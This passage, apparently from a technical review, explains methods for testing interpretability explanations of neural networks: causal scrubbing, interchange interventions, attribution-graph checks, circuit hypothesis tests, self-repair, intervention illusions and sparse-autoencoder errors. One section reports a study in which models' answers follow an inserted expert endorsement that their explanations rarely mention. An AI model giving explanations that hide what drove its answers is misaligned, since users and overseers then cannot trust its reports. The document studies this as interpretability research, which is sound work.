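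Averaging caused the next problem. At the word "Democratic", one first-layer head attended to every earlier "Democratic" in the text. Its average attention over many texts looked quite different, because the earlier copies could be anywhere. The team left this head and three others untouched and recovered 91%, but this made the hypothesis less specific about what those heads did. They then noticed that, in the first layer, attending to a copy of a word has the same effect as attending to the word itself, so they could pretend that three of the heads always attended to the current token. This deliberate idealization recovered 86% with a much more specific explanation.

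The work had little influence on how others tested their explanations. In a later comment on the post, one of its co-authors called its main contribution "negative results about interpretability" and wrote that these results had led the team to abandon the field a few months afterwards. The co-author attributed the slow uptake partly to the work of implementing the method and partly to the fact that it makes explanations look bad. Another reader replied that explanations of very small networks, such as those trained on modular arithmetic, had held up well when tested this way. The Redwood team also became less sure of its own scores. A few months later, one researcher's biggest regret was having believed that they knew how to interpret the scores.

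### Swaps that should change the answer

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should preserve the behaviour. Researchers can also make swaps that should change it in a particular way. In an *interchange intervention*, they run a network on one input, called the base, but give some of its activations the values they have on another input, called the source. They make the corresponding swap in the algorithm that is supposed to explain the network, and compare the results:

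interchange intervention accuracy = (swaps after which network and algorithm agree) / (all swaps tested)

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where each input is 1 for true or 0 for false. It has two intermediate activations:

H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

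H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if H₁ + H₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1, so it gives the right output for all four possible inputs. The obvious explanation is that it stores the first input in H₁ and the second in H₂, then combines them.

We can test this by swapping H₁, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the algorithm, the first value changes from false to true, the second is already true, and the output becomes "true". In the network, H₁ becomes 0.60 and H₂ stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the output is still "false". The explanation fails here, although it matched the network on every input. Of the 16 pairs of base and source, this is the only one on which swapping H₁ gives a mismatch. The explanation's accuracy is therefore 15/16, or 94%, even though both values are in the wrong place.

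The algorithm itself is fine. Each activation mixes the two inputs, and rotating the pair (H₁, H₂) by 20 degrees separates them again. If the researcher matches the algorithm's values to the rotated activations, every swap gives the predicted result. Geiger and colleagues built a method that finds such rotations by training, and it reached 100% on two larger tasks. (Researchers have to restrict this kind of search, because with no limit on the transformation the test becomes trivial.)

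One of those tasks was to judge whether a sentence follows from another that differs from it by a single word. The method found a part of the activations that behaved exactly as if it stored the relation between the two words, such as that "dog" entails "mammal". Closer analysis showed that this part could be separated into representations of the two words themselves. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the network had stored the words side by side and had not yet computed the relation, which the method's perfect accuracy had not revealed.

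Geiger (2025) later placed causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and several other methods within one theory of *causal abstraction*, the relation in which interventions on a simple algorithm have the same effects as corresponding interventions on a network.

### Checking an attribution graph

Interventions matter even more for attribution graphs. The replacement model behind each graph matches the original network on the chosen prompt only because researchers have corrected it to match, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that they do by altering features in the original network and checking whether later features and the output changed as the graph predicted.

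An 18-layer model completed one prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", with "DAG". In the graph, the features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each support features for writing that word's initial, which in turn support the answer. The researchers reversed the sign of the features for one word at a time, and each time the features for that word's initial weakened, as predicted. A group of features for writing "DA" weakened when they reversed the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics".

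They also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. In the graph, one path computed the last digit while others estimated the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the estimate mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. That answer has the right tens digit, and its last digit could be explained by the model adding 9 + 9, but the same explanation failed when the features for 9 were suppressed. It predicted 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, and the model answered 91. The researchers warned against reading much into such arithmetic.

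One test compared, across many pairs of features, the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the actual effect of removing the first. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order. A graph this accurate is a good guide to which experiment to try next, but some of its arrows will be wrong.

Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the replacement model and the original network and tracked the effects through later layers. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The differences grew with each layer, and the errors in the effects' sizes were much larger than the errors in their directions. Replacement models with more features did worse on this test, even though they reconstructed the network's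 activations better. The researchers suspect the cause is the frozen normalisation factors, which can't rescale the effects of a change as they do in the original network.

The perturbation experiments could not test the frozen attention patterns in the same way, because the researchers held attention fixed in the original network too. In the acronym graph, "National" has almost no influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues think the word may act mainly by changing where the network attends, which both the graph and the experiments leave out.

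### Testing published circuits

Researchers also need to know how large an intervention's effect should be before it counts for or against a circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a randomly chosen input, the circuit and the full network should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
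- **Independence.** After the researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full network's performance.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should do more damage than removing one that the researchers have added at random.

They applied these tests to six circuits. Two came from networks compiled from short programs, so the right circuit was known, and both passed all three tests. Researchers had found the other four in trained networks, and none passed the equivalence test. A circuit for induction passed the other two. A circuit that predicts variable names in the documentation of Python functions passed only minimality. The indirect object circuit failed all three, and so did a GPT-2 small circuit for completing phrases like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

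The failures on minimality are the easiest to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect object circuit, and about half of those in the year circuit, with little effect on how well either circuit matched the network. The circuit diagrams therefore showed some connections as necessary when the network's behaviour on the task did not depend on them.

Failing the equivalence test could indicate only a tiny error. The test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the network, not by how much, so a circuit that scored a thousandth of a logit lower on every sentence would fail. Large errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, as they can in the 87% score for the indirect object circuit. Shi and colleagues describe their ideal tests as stringent, but they did not measure how often a flawed circuit would pass the equivalence and independence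 tests by chance.

They therefore also compared the circuits with random ones. The indirect object and year circuits matched the network better than random circuits containing 90% of the network's connections. In all four trained networks, removing the published circuit did more harm than removing a random one of the same size from the rest of the network. The circuits had partly identified where the network does the computation, even though their diagrams were wrong in places.

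### Stating which changes a claim covers

An explanation may predict the effects of small changes well and large ones badly. A single score hides this unless researchers also report which interventions it covers. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that they state this in advance, as a distribution D of inputs and a distribution Π of interventions. The quantity to estimate is then

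θ = average of Y(X, I), with input X drawn from D and intervention I drawn from Π

where Y is a score between 0 and 1, such as whether network and explanation agree after a swap. If researchers fix the number of tests n beforehand, then with probability at least 1 − δ their estimate lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true θ. For 2,000 tests and 95% confidence, that is about 3 percentage points. But researchers usually look at results as they come in and are tempted to stop when the score looks good, which invalidates this margin. A version that remains valid however often they look has a margin of 7 points. Asiaee recommends a more elaborate method that takes advantage of scores that vary little. On circuits for the indirect object task, it reduced the margin to about half a point.

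The choice of interventions mattered far more than any of these margins. Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits and compressed one of its layers from 512 units to 256, keeping the units whose activations varied most. The compressed network served as the explanation. When each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. At a 50% chance, agreement fell to 69%. A paper that reported only the 99% figure would not show how quickly agreement falls as swaps become more likely.

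Researchers can also direct their tests at likely failures. They then give less weight to the interventions they over-sampled, so that θ still refers to the original distribution. In Asiaee's experiments, this targeted testing was slower to certify a good explanation, taking 131 tests instead of 64 in one case, but it was more useful for finding failures.

A certificate does not show that the score measures the right thing. On the indirect object task, Asiaee ran GPT-2 small on altered prompts and restored the activations of selected heads to their values on the original prompts. Restoring three Name Mover Heads recovered 96% of the original behaviour, and restoring 13 heads recovered 97%. The Name Movers write the answer near the end of the computation, so restoring their outputs brings back the answer along with the results of whatever earlier steps produced it. A researcher could therefore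 get the high score for three heads without knowing anything about those steps. Asiaee also distinguishes more generally between estimating an effect reliably and showing that an explanation has captured the right causal structure.

### From a failed prediction to its cause

When a prediction fails, researchers learn that at least one of the claims behind it is false, even if they had never thought to question any of them. They still have to find out which one. In the network that computes "x₁ and x₂", the researcher had the right algorithm but looked for its values in the wrong place, and a wrong algorithm could have produced the same mismatch. In Ameisen and colleagues' case, the frozen normalisation factors are a plausible cause, but the researchers would have to let those factors vary to confirm it.

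Testing claims one at a time helps to narrow down where an explanation is wrong. In the induction study, the query claim scored lower than the key and value claims, and correcting it produced the largest improvements. But the total loss cannot simply be divided among the three claims. The standard claims about query, key and value lost 49, 21 and 10 percentage points when tested separately, a total of 80, but 65 when tested together.

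Redwood's final explanation of the bracket checker did not recover 28% of the performance. The team had some evidence that head 1.1, which they had treated as unimportant, detects some closing brackets that come too early and passes the information to head 2.0. They thought this probably accounted for part of the gap, but they could not tell from the score how much, or what accounted for the rest.

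## How can a test by intervention mislead?

Intervention tests also depend on simplifications. A researcher who replaces one activation and measures the effect usually assumes the rest of the network still works as before. But later components receive inputs they would never normally get, and some compensate for what the researcher removed. Researchers can therefore reject a good explanation, or accept a bad one, because of how they tested it.

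### Circuits in an unfamiliar context

To test a circuit on its own, researchers replace the signals that reach it from the rest of the network. The circuit's components then receive inputs they may never get in the intact network. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this *context distortion* in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* and ask whether it can make a worse circuit score higher than a better one.

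They compared only circuits of the same size, since a larger circuit keeps more of the network and usually does better for that reason alone. They gave each circuit two scores. One was its faithfulness on 100 prompts:

F = −(average KL divergence between the network's output probabilities and the circuit's)

KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical, so a higher F is better. The other score, Q, measured the circuit's agreement with the network's answers on 100 new prompts. A pair of circuits counted as misranked if the one with the lower Q had the higher F.

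Geng and colleagues first made circuits by hand, so that a search method could not be the source of any errors. They swapped some of the connections in a published circuit for the same number of others. On four language-model tasks, faithfulness misranked 4% to 8% of the pairs of circuits when the replacement signals came from another prompt (resampling). Other replacements usually did worse. In the Greater-Than task, the year-completion task from Shi and colleagues' tests, Q is the share of completions that give a later year. The misranking rate was 4.4% with resampling, 6.2% with averages and 53.4% with zeros, which is about the same as chance. The circuits wrongly ranked higher with zeros gave a valid year 26 percentage points less often than their rivals. Averages can also do worse than zeros. When the team compared the published indirect object circuit with edited versions of it, averages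 misranked 34% of the pairs and zeros only 4%.

Researchers often find circuits with software, so the team repeated the comparison on the output of four discovery methods. ACDC tries removing connections one at a time and keeps those that matter. EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge-SP trains a mask over all the connections at once. With resampling, faithfulness misranked 13.2% of the pairs from Edge-SP, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. Most of these mistakes mattered little, since choosing the wrong circuit lowered Q by only one or two percentage points on average. With zeros, the error rates rose to between 38% and 44%.

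Some misranking would occur without any distortion, because F and Q measure different things. A slight shift in the probabilities can change the top answer when a larger one would not. To test whether context contributed, Geng and colleagues selected 100 errors that had recurred on new prompts and lost at least half a point. They left both circuits in each pair unchanged and restored random selections of the outside signals to their values in the intact network, trying up to 50 selections per pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection put the better circuit ahead, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. The team restored signals in groups, and in 60 pairs about 5% of the groups was enough.

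Over fifty attempts, a close ranking has many chances to change. The experiment therefore shows that context can determine which circuit ranks first, but not that context caused most of the original errors. As Geng and colleagues acknowledge, the restored signals may also have given a circuit information it could not have computed itself.

Their measure, Q, has a similar weakness. A circuit can't run without something in place of the missing signals, so they used resampling to measure Q too. Strictly, the 53.4% figure shows that zeros and resampling rank circuits differently, and a researcher who thought zeros were the right test could say that resampling had made the errors. Resampling probably did so well partly because Q also relies on it. Q does have some independent support, though. In ten small models from the InterpBench benchmark, whose mechanisms are known, the true circuits scored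 at least 97%, and Q generally fell as the team replaced more of a circuit.

Researchers already knew that scores depend on the choice of replacement. Geng and colleagues cite Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, who re-examined three published circuits in 2024. The 87% figure for the indirect object circuit came from replacing whole attention heads. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced every connection missing from the circuit diagram, the average rose to nearly 150%, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole network did. Another circuit, for recalling which sport an athlete plays, scored well when the replacements were averages but scored zero with resampling. Miller and colleagues concluded that the choice of replacement partly defines the task. If the replacements are zeros, for example, the indirect object circuit also has to include the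 parts of the network that determine that a name should come next.

Miller and colleagues recommend matching the test to the claim. If researchers describe a circuit as a set of connections at particular words, they should replace the other connections at those words rather than whole heads. Geng and colleagues suggest that a circuit's description should also include the outside signals it depends on, but they do not offer a better score or explain how to isolate a circuit without distorting its context.

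### When another part can do the same job

Suppose part of a network computes "a OR b", and both a and b are true. Replacing either one with "false" doesn't change the output, because the other is still true. A researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although replacing both would change the output.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, work out when this happens. They distinguish two ways to intervene. A researcher can start from a normal run and break one part, using its activation from an altered prompt. Or the researcher can start from a run on the altered prompt and restore one part to its normal value. The result depends on how the two parts combine:

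| How the parts combine | Break one part in a normal run | Restore one part in a broken run |
|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary (AND) | Effect lost | No change |
| Either is enough (OR) | No change | Effect restored |
| Their contributions add up | Effect partly lost | Effect partly restored |

Most discovery methods only break parts in a normal run, so they handle an OR of two inputs, a and b, badly. Methods that estimate each connection's effect from gradients miss both inputs. A program that removes connections one after another does slightly better, because it discards a and then keeps b, since removing both would change the output. The resulting circuit matches the network's output perfectly, but it lacks half of the mechanism, and which half depends on the order of the search.

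As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose running both kinds of test. Connections that only the breaking test finds belong to AND combinations, those that only the restoring test finds belong to OR combinations, and those that both find make separate contributions. They added this to three circuit discovery methods and applied them to GPT-2 small. Removing the resulting circuits from the network did more damage than removing ordinary circuits of the same size, and the new circuits also varied less between runs. On the indirect object task, the OR connections into a component came almost entirely from heads that Wang and colleagues had put in the same class, while the AND connections typically came from heads in different classes.

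The new circuits were no more faithful than the old ones, which Chen and colleagues say makes it hard to show directly that the new ones are better. The result also shows that faithfulness is a poor measure of redundancy, since a circuit with one of two interchangeable parts scores as well as a circuit with both.

The sorting works only if the two tests select about the same number of connections. Otherwise, some of the additive ones end up in the wrong group. Chen and colleagues also analyse combinations that feed directly into the output, and nested ones can escape both tests. For example, in "(a AND b) OR (c AND d)", if all four parts are true, breaking any one leaves the other pair intact. If all four are false, restoring any one completes neither pair. A researcher would have to change at least two parts together to see an effect.

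In real networks, the spare part is often inactive until another part fails. This is called *self-repair*, and the Backup Name Mover Heads in the indirect object circuit were the first known example. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found a second mechanism in the same circuit. When three Name Mover Heads were removed, two of the heads that normally lower the right name's score accounted for 39% of the repair. These heads lower the score of a name that earlier heads are already promoting. Without the Name Movers, the right name is promoted less, so these heads lower its score less.

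*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect across a whole model, Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of ordinary text. Each head adds a certain amount directly to a token's logit, so without any repair, removing that amount should lower the logit by as much. The difference is the self-repair:

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct contribution)

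If removing a head cuts its direct contribution to a logit by 2 but the logit falls by only 0.5, later components have made up the other 1.5, an effect called self-repair. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, but it was imperfect, so removing them still had a small, noticeable effect. A researcher who measures only the final effect will therefore tend to underestimate such heads rather than miss them. Measuring the direct contribution as well shows how much later components made up.

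Researchers can also look for backups by removing the same part from the circuit and the full network and comparing their scores. Niels and Iván, two participants in a training programme for AI safety researchers, give a small example. Component A does the first half of a task, and B₁ does the second half while suppressing a backup, B₂. A circuit of A and B₁ performs as well as the full network. But if the researcher removes B₁ from both, the circuit's score drops to half while the full network's stays the same because B₂ takes over, which shows that the circuit is missing something.

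Wang and colleagues used this test on their own circuit. The full test requires removing every possible subset of the circuit's parts. With 26 heads there are about 67 million subsets, so they tried random ones, whole classes of heads, and subsets found by searching for the largest mismatch. A description of how GPT-2 small normally completes the sentence can leave out the circuit's backups, but they are needed to predict what will happen after an engineer deletes the Name Movers.

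### Parts that cancel out

Take a network whose output is

Y = A + B − C

where B and C are always equal. A researcher who explains the output as simply A will be right on every input. But the network also computes B and C, and each has an effect on the output. To test whether they matter, the researcher replaces them with their values on some other input, the donor. If both values come from the same donor, they are still equal and still cancel out, so the explanation passes. If B comes from one donor and C from another, they may differ. Suppose that B is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The output then stays the same half the time and moves by 2 the other half, so the mean squared change is 2, and the explanation fails.

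In causal scrubbing, Redwood Research used one donor for all the supposedly unimportant inputs to the same component, so a pair like B and C would go unnoticed. The team chose this because, with separate donors, the score would depend on how the researcher drew the network, for example whether an attention layer appeared as one component or as twelve heads. Separate donors also produce combinations that never occur naturally, and a network may fail on those for uninteresting reasons. In an appendix, Redwood Research describes both versions as reasonable tests of slightly different hypotheses. Here, a shared donor tests the hypothesis that B and C don't matter as a pair, which is true, while separate donors test the hypothesis that neither matters individually, which is false. A researcher who runs both tests and gets different answers has found a relationship between B and C that the explanation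 left out.

Replacing a component's output with zero can also mislead when components cancel each other out. In another of Niels and Iván's examples, A does the whole task, but the network also adds a constant +1 and a constant −1. Removing either constant alone ruins the output, so testing one component at a time makes all three look necessary, even though removing both constants together leaves the output unchanged. Resampling would not detect the constants, singly or together, because a constant has the same value on every donor. Niels and Iván therefore recommend removing groups of components as well as single ones when judging whether a circuit is as small as possible.

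Errors can also cancel between inputs when researchers average a score. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests this with a program that should add up a list of numbers but always gives an answer 2 too high. The last number in the list is always +1 or −1. The false explanation being tested is that the program ignores this last number, so the test replaces it at random. In a quarter of cases, the replacement lowers the answer by 2, which corrects it. In another quarter, it raises the answer by 2, so the error grows to 4. In the rest, the error stays at 2. The average error is therefore still 2, and the false explanation scores 100%.

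Looking at each input separately would have exposed this. So would comparing the altered program's answers with the original program's instead of with the correct ones, since half of the answers changed by 2. But Redwood argued for using average performance because some of what a network does is noise, and comparing individual outputs penalises an explanation for failing to reproduce that noise. This argument is reasonable if the researcher wants to explain only why the network does well on average, but weak if they want to know how it arrives at particular answers.

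Redwood Research also warned about parts of a model that suppress a rule of thumb in cases where it would fail. On inputs where the rule works, these parts only do harm, so leaving them out improves the score. This improvement can hide the loss from leaving out something useful, so an incomplete explanation may seem complete. The heads that lower the right name's score in the indirect object circuit could have this effect. As a remedy, the team proposed letting an adversary add detail to the explanation wherever this changes the score most. The adversary could, for instance, require separate donors for B and C.

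### Interventions that create their own effect

Researchers often swap only part of an activation. They choose one direction, replace the activation's component along it with the component from another input, and conclude from the effect that this direction carries some concept. Makelov, Lange and colleagues showed how this can go wrong in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Their example is a network with three neurons, which we can write as

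h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output y always equals the input x, which reaches it only through the third neuron, h₃. The first neuron, h₁, also carries x but has no effect on the output. The second, h₂, would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero.

If the input is 1 and we swap in the component from an input of 5 along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally, the sum h₁ + h₂ rises from 1 to 5. The swap divides the increase equally between the two neurons, so h₁ becomes 3, h₂ becomes 2 and h₃ stays at 1. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as it would be if this direction carried x to the output. But the network never works this way without the swap, which takes information from h₁, a neuron with no influence on the output, and writes it into h₂, which is normally silent.

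To detect this, Makelov and colleagues suggest dropping the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and repeating the swap. Dropping h₁ leaves h₂, which is zero for both inputs, so the effect disappears. They also suggest checking how much the remaining part varies on ordinary inputs.

Wu and colleagues disputed this account in a reply in 2024. They argued that even good explanations can count as illusions on Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the illusions reported in real networks came from the way the team had trained and tested its directions. The three-neuron network shows why the definition is delicate. Raising h₃ by 1 is the same as making two changes in succession:

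1. Raise h₃ by 1 and lower h₂ by ½, which leaves the output unchanged.
2. Raise h₂ by ½, which changes a neuron that is normally silent.

Splitting the activation this way makes even the neuron that produces the entire effect look like an illusion. Researchers therefore need a reason beyond the arithmetic to divide an activation one way rather than another.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare each direction with the whole activation, so they don't have to choose a division. They found that swapping along a direction learned by distributed alignment search, the training method that Geiger and colleagues developed for finding directions, often changes the output more than swapping the entire activation. They proved that if researchers split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part approximately add up to the effect of swapping the whole.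 Swapping one part can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole only if swapping the rest has an opposite effect on the output.

In the three-neuron network, the effects of the separate directions add up exactly to the effect of swapping everything, which raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5. The direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ has an effect of +4, h₃ has an effect of +4, and the remaining direction, in which h₁ rises as h₂ falls, has an effect of −4. A direction chosen purely for its effect can move the output by as much as 8.3 or so, about twice as much as the real change of input does.

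Training tends to find such directions when it rewards a larger effect. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests, a small language model completed film reviews with "terrible" or "great". A learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole review did, and the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8 across six small models. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the directions to match the real effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend reporting the effect of swapping the whole activation at the same place alongside any learned result. This helps catch exaggerated effects, but it would miss Makelov and colleagues' example, where the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation.

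Swapping whole activations can also mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) reports that common interventions routinely produce activations unlike any that occur in normal use. This is harmless if later components ignore the difference, but a problem if the unusual activation triggers a pathway that the network never normally uses. The paper leaves open how to tell the two cases apart.

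Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by adding hidden pathways to four language models. Each added unit becomes active only when the activation along a certain direction exceeds its highest value on the test prompts. The models therefore behave normally on those prompts, but an intervention can activate the units. Liu and Chen repeated each intervention with the pathways switched off, so they could see which successes had depended on the pathways.

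Measuring how far an altered activation lies from normal ones can fail to identify these cases. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did worse than chance because successes that used a hidden pathway tended to lie closer to normal activations than genuine successes did.

Liu and Chen's own method repeats the intervention while holding each neuron later in the network within the range it has in normal runs that end in the same answer, then measures how much of the network's preference for that answer disappears. The method scored 0.82 or higher when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. It did much worse when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, scoring between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Moving the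 activations towards similar normal ones beforehand helped in most of those cases.

The experiments also bear on the dispute over how often such illusions occur in practice. In models with hidden pathways that pushed neurons out of range, at least 81% of the successes of distributed alignment search on the "he" or "she" task relied mainly on those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of successes on a grammar task relied on such neurons when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions that account for most of the normal variation. Training will therefore exploit an unused pathway if there is one, but there was little sign that it had found any in most of these models. The check could have missed pathways that use unusual combinations of individually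 normal neuron values.

Even an intervention that produces normal activations may work for a reason unrelated to the concept under study. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. The sentence made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but the models rarely mentioned the expert when they explained their answers. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation behind the explanation still used the expert's opinion.

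An intervention can change a model's output merely by inserting foreign activations, whatever information they carry. In one test, copying activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage moved the measured output by 0.194, which on its own might have suggested that the option the expert had endorsed mattered. Copying them from a run in which the expert had endorsed a different wrong option moved the output by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from the insertion itself.

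Eftekharizadeh also trained a direction to identify the option that the expert had named. In one model the direction was very accurate, and changing the activation along it had a larger effect than changing it along a random direction with similar statistics. Eftekharizadeh then repeated the training with scrambled labels, so that the new direction could not represent the expert's choice. Changing the activation along this new direction still produced 61% to 76% of the effect.

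A fourth model passed the scrambled-label test on one measure. Eftekharizadeh then checked how much each intervention had changed the activations, since two directions of equal length can produce edits of very different sizes. The edits along the trained and scrambled directions differed in size, and this may explain their different effects, rather than anything the trained direction represented.

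## What is in the part of the model that the explanation leaves out?

If an explanation leaves out only noise, the part left out should look random, and removing it should barely affect the network. A researcher can therefore look for unrecognised simplifications by studying that part. If it follows a pattern, or if the network's output depends on it, the explanation has probably simplified something that matters.

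Sparse autoencoders and transcoders make this easy, because a researcher can subtract what they produce from what the network computed. For an activation h and its reconstruction ĥ, the *reconstruction error* is h − ĥ. The usual summary is the *fraction of variance unexplained*:

FVU = (sum of ‖h − ĥ‖² over all activations) / (sum of ‖h − h̄‖² over all activations)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and always guessing the average scores 1.

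Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and on four inputs it equals (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The average is (0, 0), so each activation has a squared distance of 3² + 1² = 10 from it. An explanation that keeps only the first number reconstructs (3, 1) as (3, 0), with a squared error of 1, and the error is the same on the other three inputs. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is therefore 4/40, or 10%. The explanation has lost nothing of interest if later layers don't use the second number. But if that number records whether a noun is plural, and later layers use it to choose a verb form, the explanation has lost that whole computation.

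An autoencoder's errors are never strictly random, since the same activation always gives the same error. In practice, researchers ask whether a simple rule can predict the errors, and whether the errors affect the output more than noise would.

### Do the errors behave like noise?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either their reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the originals, and measured how much each replacement changed the network's next-token probabilities. In the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer updates, the reconstructions changed the probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. For the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. The gap remained when he replaced the activation of a single token, so it did not come only from errors accumulating across tokens.

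Gurnee called the errors pathological, but later work has weakened that conclusion. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes two follow-up studies that used a different kind of random change. The researchers moved an activation in the direction of the difference between two randomly chosen real activations, rather than in any direction at all. The gap between the errors and random changes disappeared against this baseline.

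A likely reason is that real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a network may hardly respond to changes in directions it rarely uses. If so, most of Gurnee's random changes were unusually harmless. His comparison is still evidence that autoencoder errors aren't featureless noise, but it doesn't show that they are especially damaging.

### Predicting the error from the activation

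Engels and colleagues asked how much of the error they could predict with linear regression, which allows only weighted sums of the numbers in the activation. In the two-number example, regression would predict the error perfectly, because the error is the second number. We'd expect this if an autoencoder had failed to learn a feature. If the error were instead +1 when the two numbers had the same sign and −1 when they had different signs, the activation would still determine it completely, but no weighted sum would predict any of it.

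The study used public autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, fitted the regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000. The regressions usually explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of the error, and 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vector itself. The reconstructions were about 10% too short, which may explain part of this result but not all of it. If it were the only cause, the predicted errors would have pointed in the same direction as the activations, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the actual figure was about 0.5. Large autoencoders also had high errors on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

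Engels and colleagues then looked at how the error changed as the autoencoders gained more features, while the number active at once stayed about the same. They divided it into three parts:

- **Absent features.** This part shrinks as the autoencoder grows. It presumably consists of features that a smaller autoencoder had no room for.
- **Linear error.** Regression can predict this part too, but their fitted curve implies that it would remain however large the autoencoder became.
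- **Nonlinear error.** Regression cannot predict this part. In the middle layers they studied most closely, it stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew.

The split between the first two parts relies on extrapolating a curve well beyond the autoencoders anyone had trained. It is also less certain that nonlinear error stays constant in other layers, since in several of them it fell somewhat as the autoencoders grew. But if the pattern holds, adding features will eventually stop helping, and a researcher who sees FVU falling along the way could expect otherwise.

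The team trained one new autoencoder on the predictable error and another on the unpredictable, or nonlinear, error to see whether the two differed in kind. The autoencoder for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower for interpretability. These differences are small. More importantly, the nonlinear error affected the network's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, which is a reason not to ignore it.

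Engels and colleagues tried to reduce the error by keeping the autoencoder's features but choosing their strengths for each activation with a slower, more careful search. This cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. They also tried to predict the error from the reconstructions of earlier parts of the network, which accounted for 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error, depending on the part, and 6% to 10% of the total error. The autoencoder's own output predicted half of the nonlinear error, but they warned that this may be misleading because they had calculated the error by subtracting that output.

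Training autoencoders on a narrower subject has since reduced the linear part of the error more effectively. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text and compared them with general-purpose ones. The specialised autoencoders left a smaller error, and linear regression could predict less of it. This fits the idea that much of the linear error consists of features that a general-purpose autoencoder could represent if it had more capacity. The remaining error was more purely nonlinear, so specialisation did not remove the part that Engels and colleagues had found hardest to reduce.

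### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs show the reconstruction error. The largest transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for their 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These errors build up from layer to layer, and without corrections, the replacement model for the 18-layer network chose the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts.

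The corrections that make the replacement model match the original model on a given prompt appear in the graph as *error nodes*. An error node has arrows leading to later features but none leading into it, because the researchers have no explanation for where its contents came from. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which introduces free software for making these graphs, warns that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its influence comes from error nodes.

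Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to summarise how much the explanation leaves out. For both, they first ignore whether each influence is positive or negative, and scale the strengths of the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1.

- The **replacement score** is the share of influence on the output that they can trace all the way back to the words of the prompt without ending at an error node.
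- The **completeness score** is the share of arrows that come from features or words rather than error nodes. Arrows into nodes with more influence on the output count for more.

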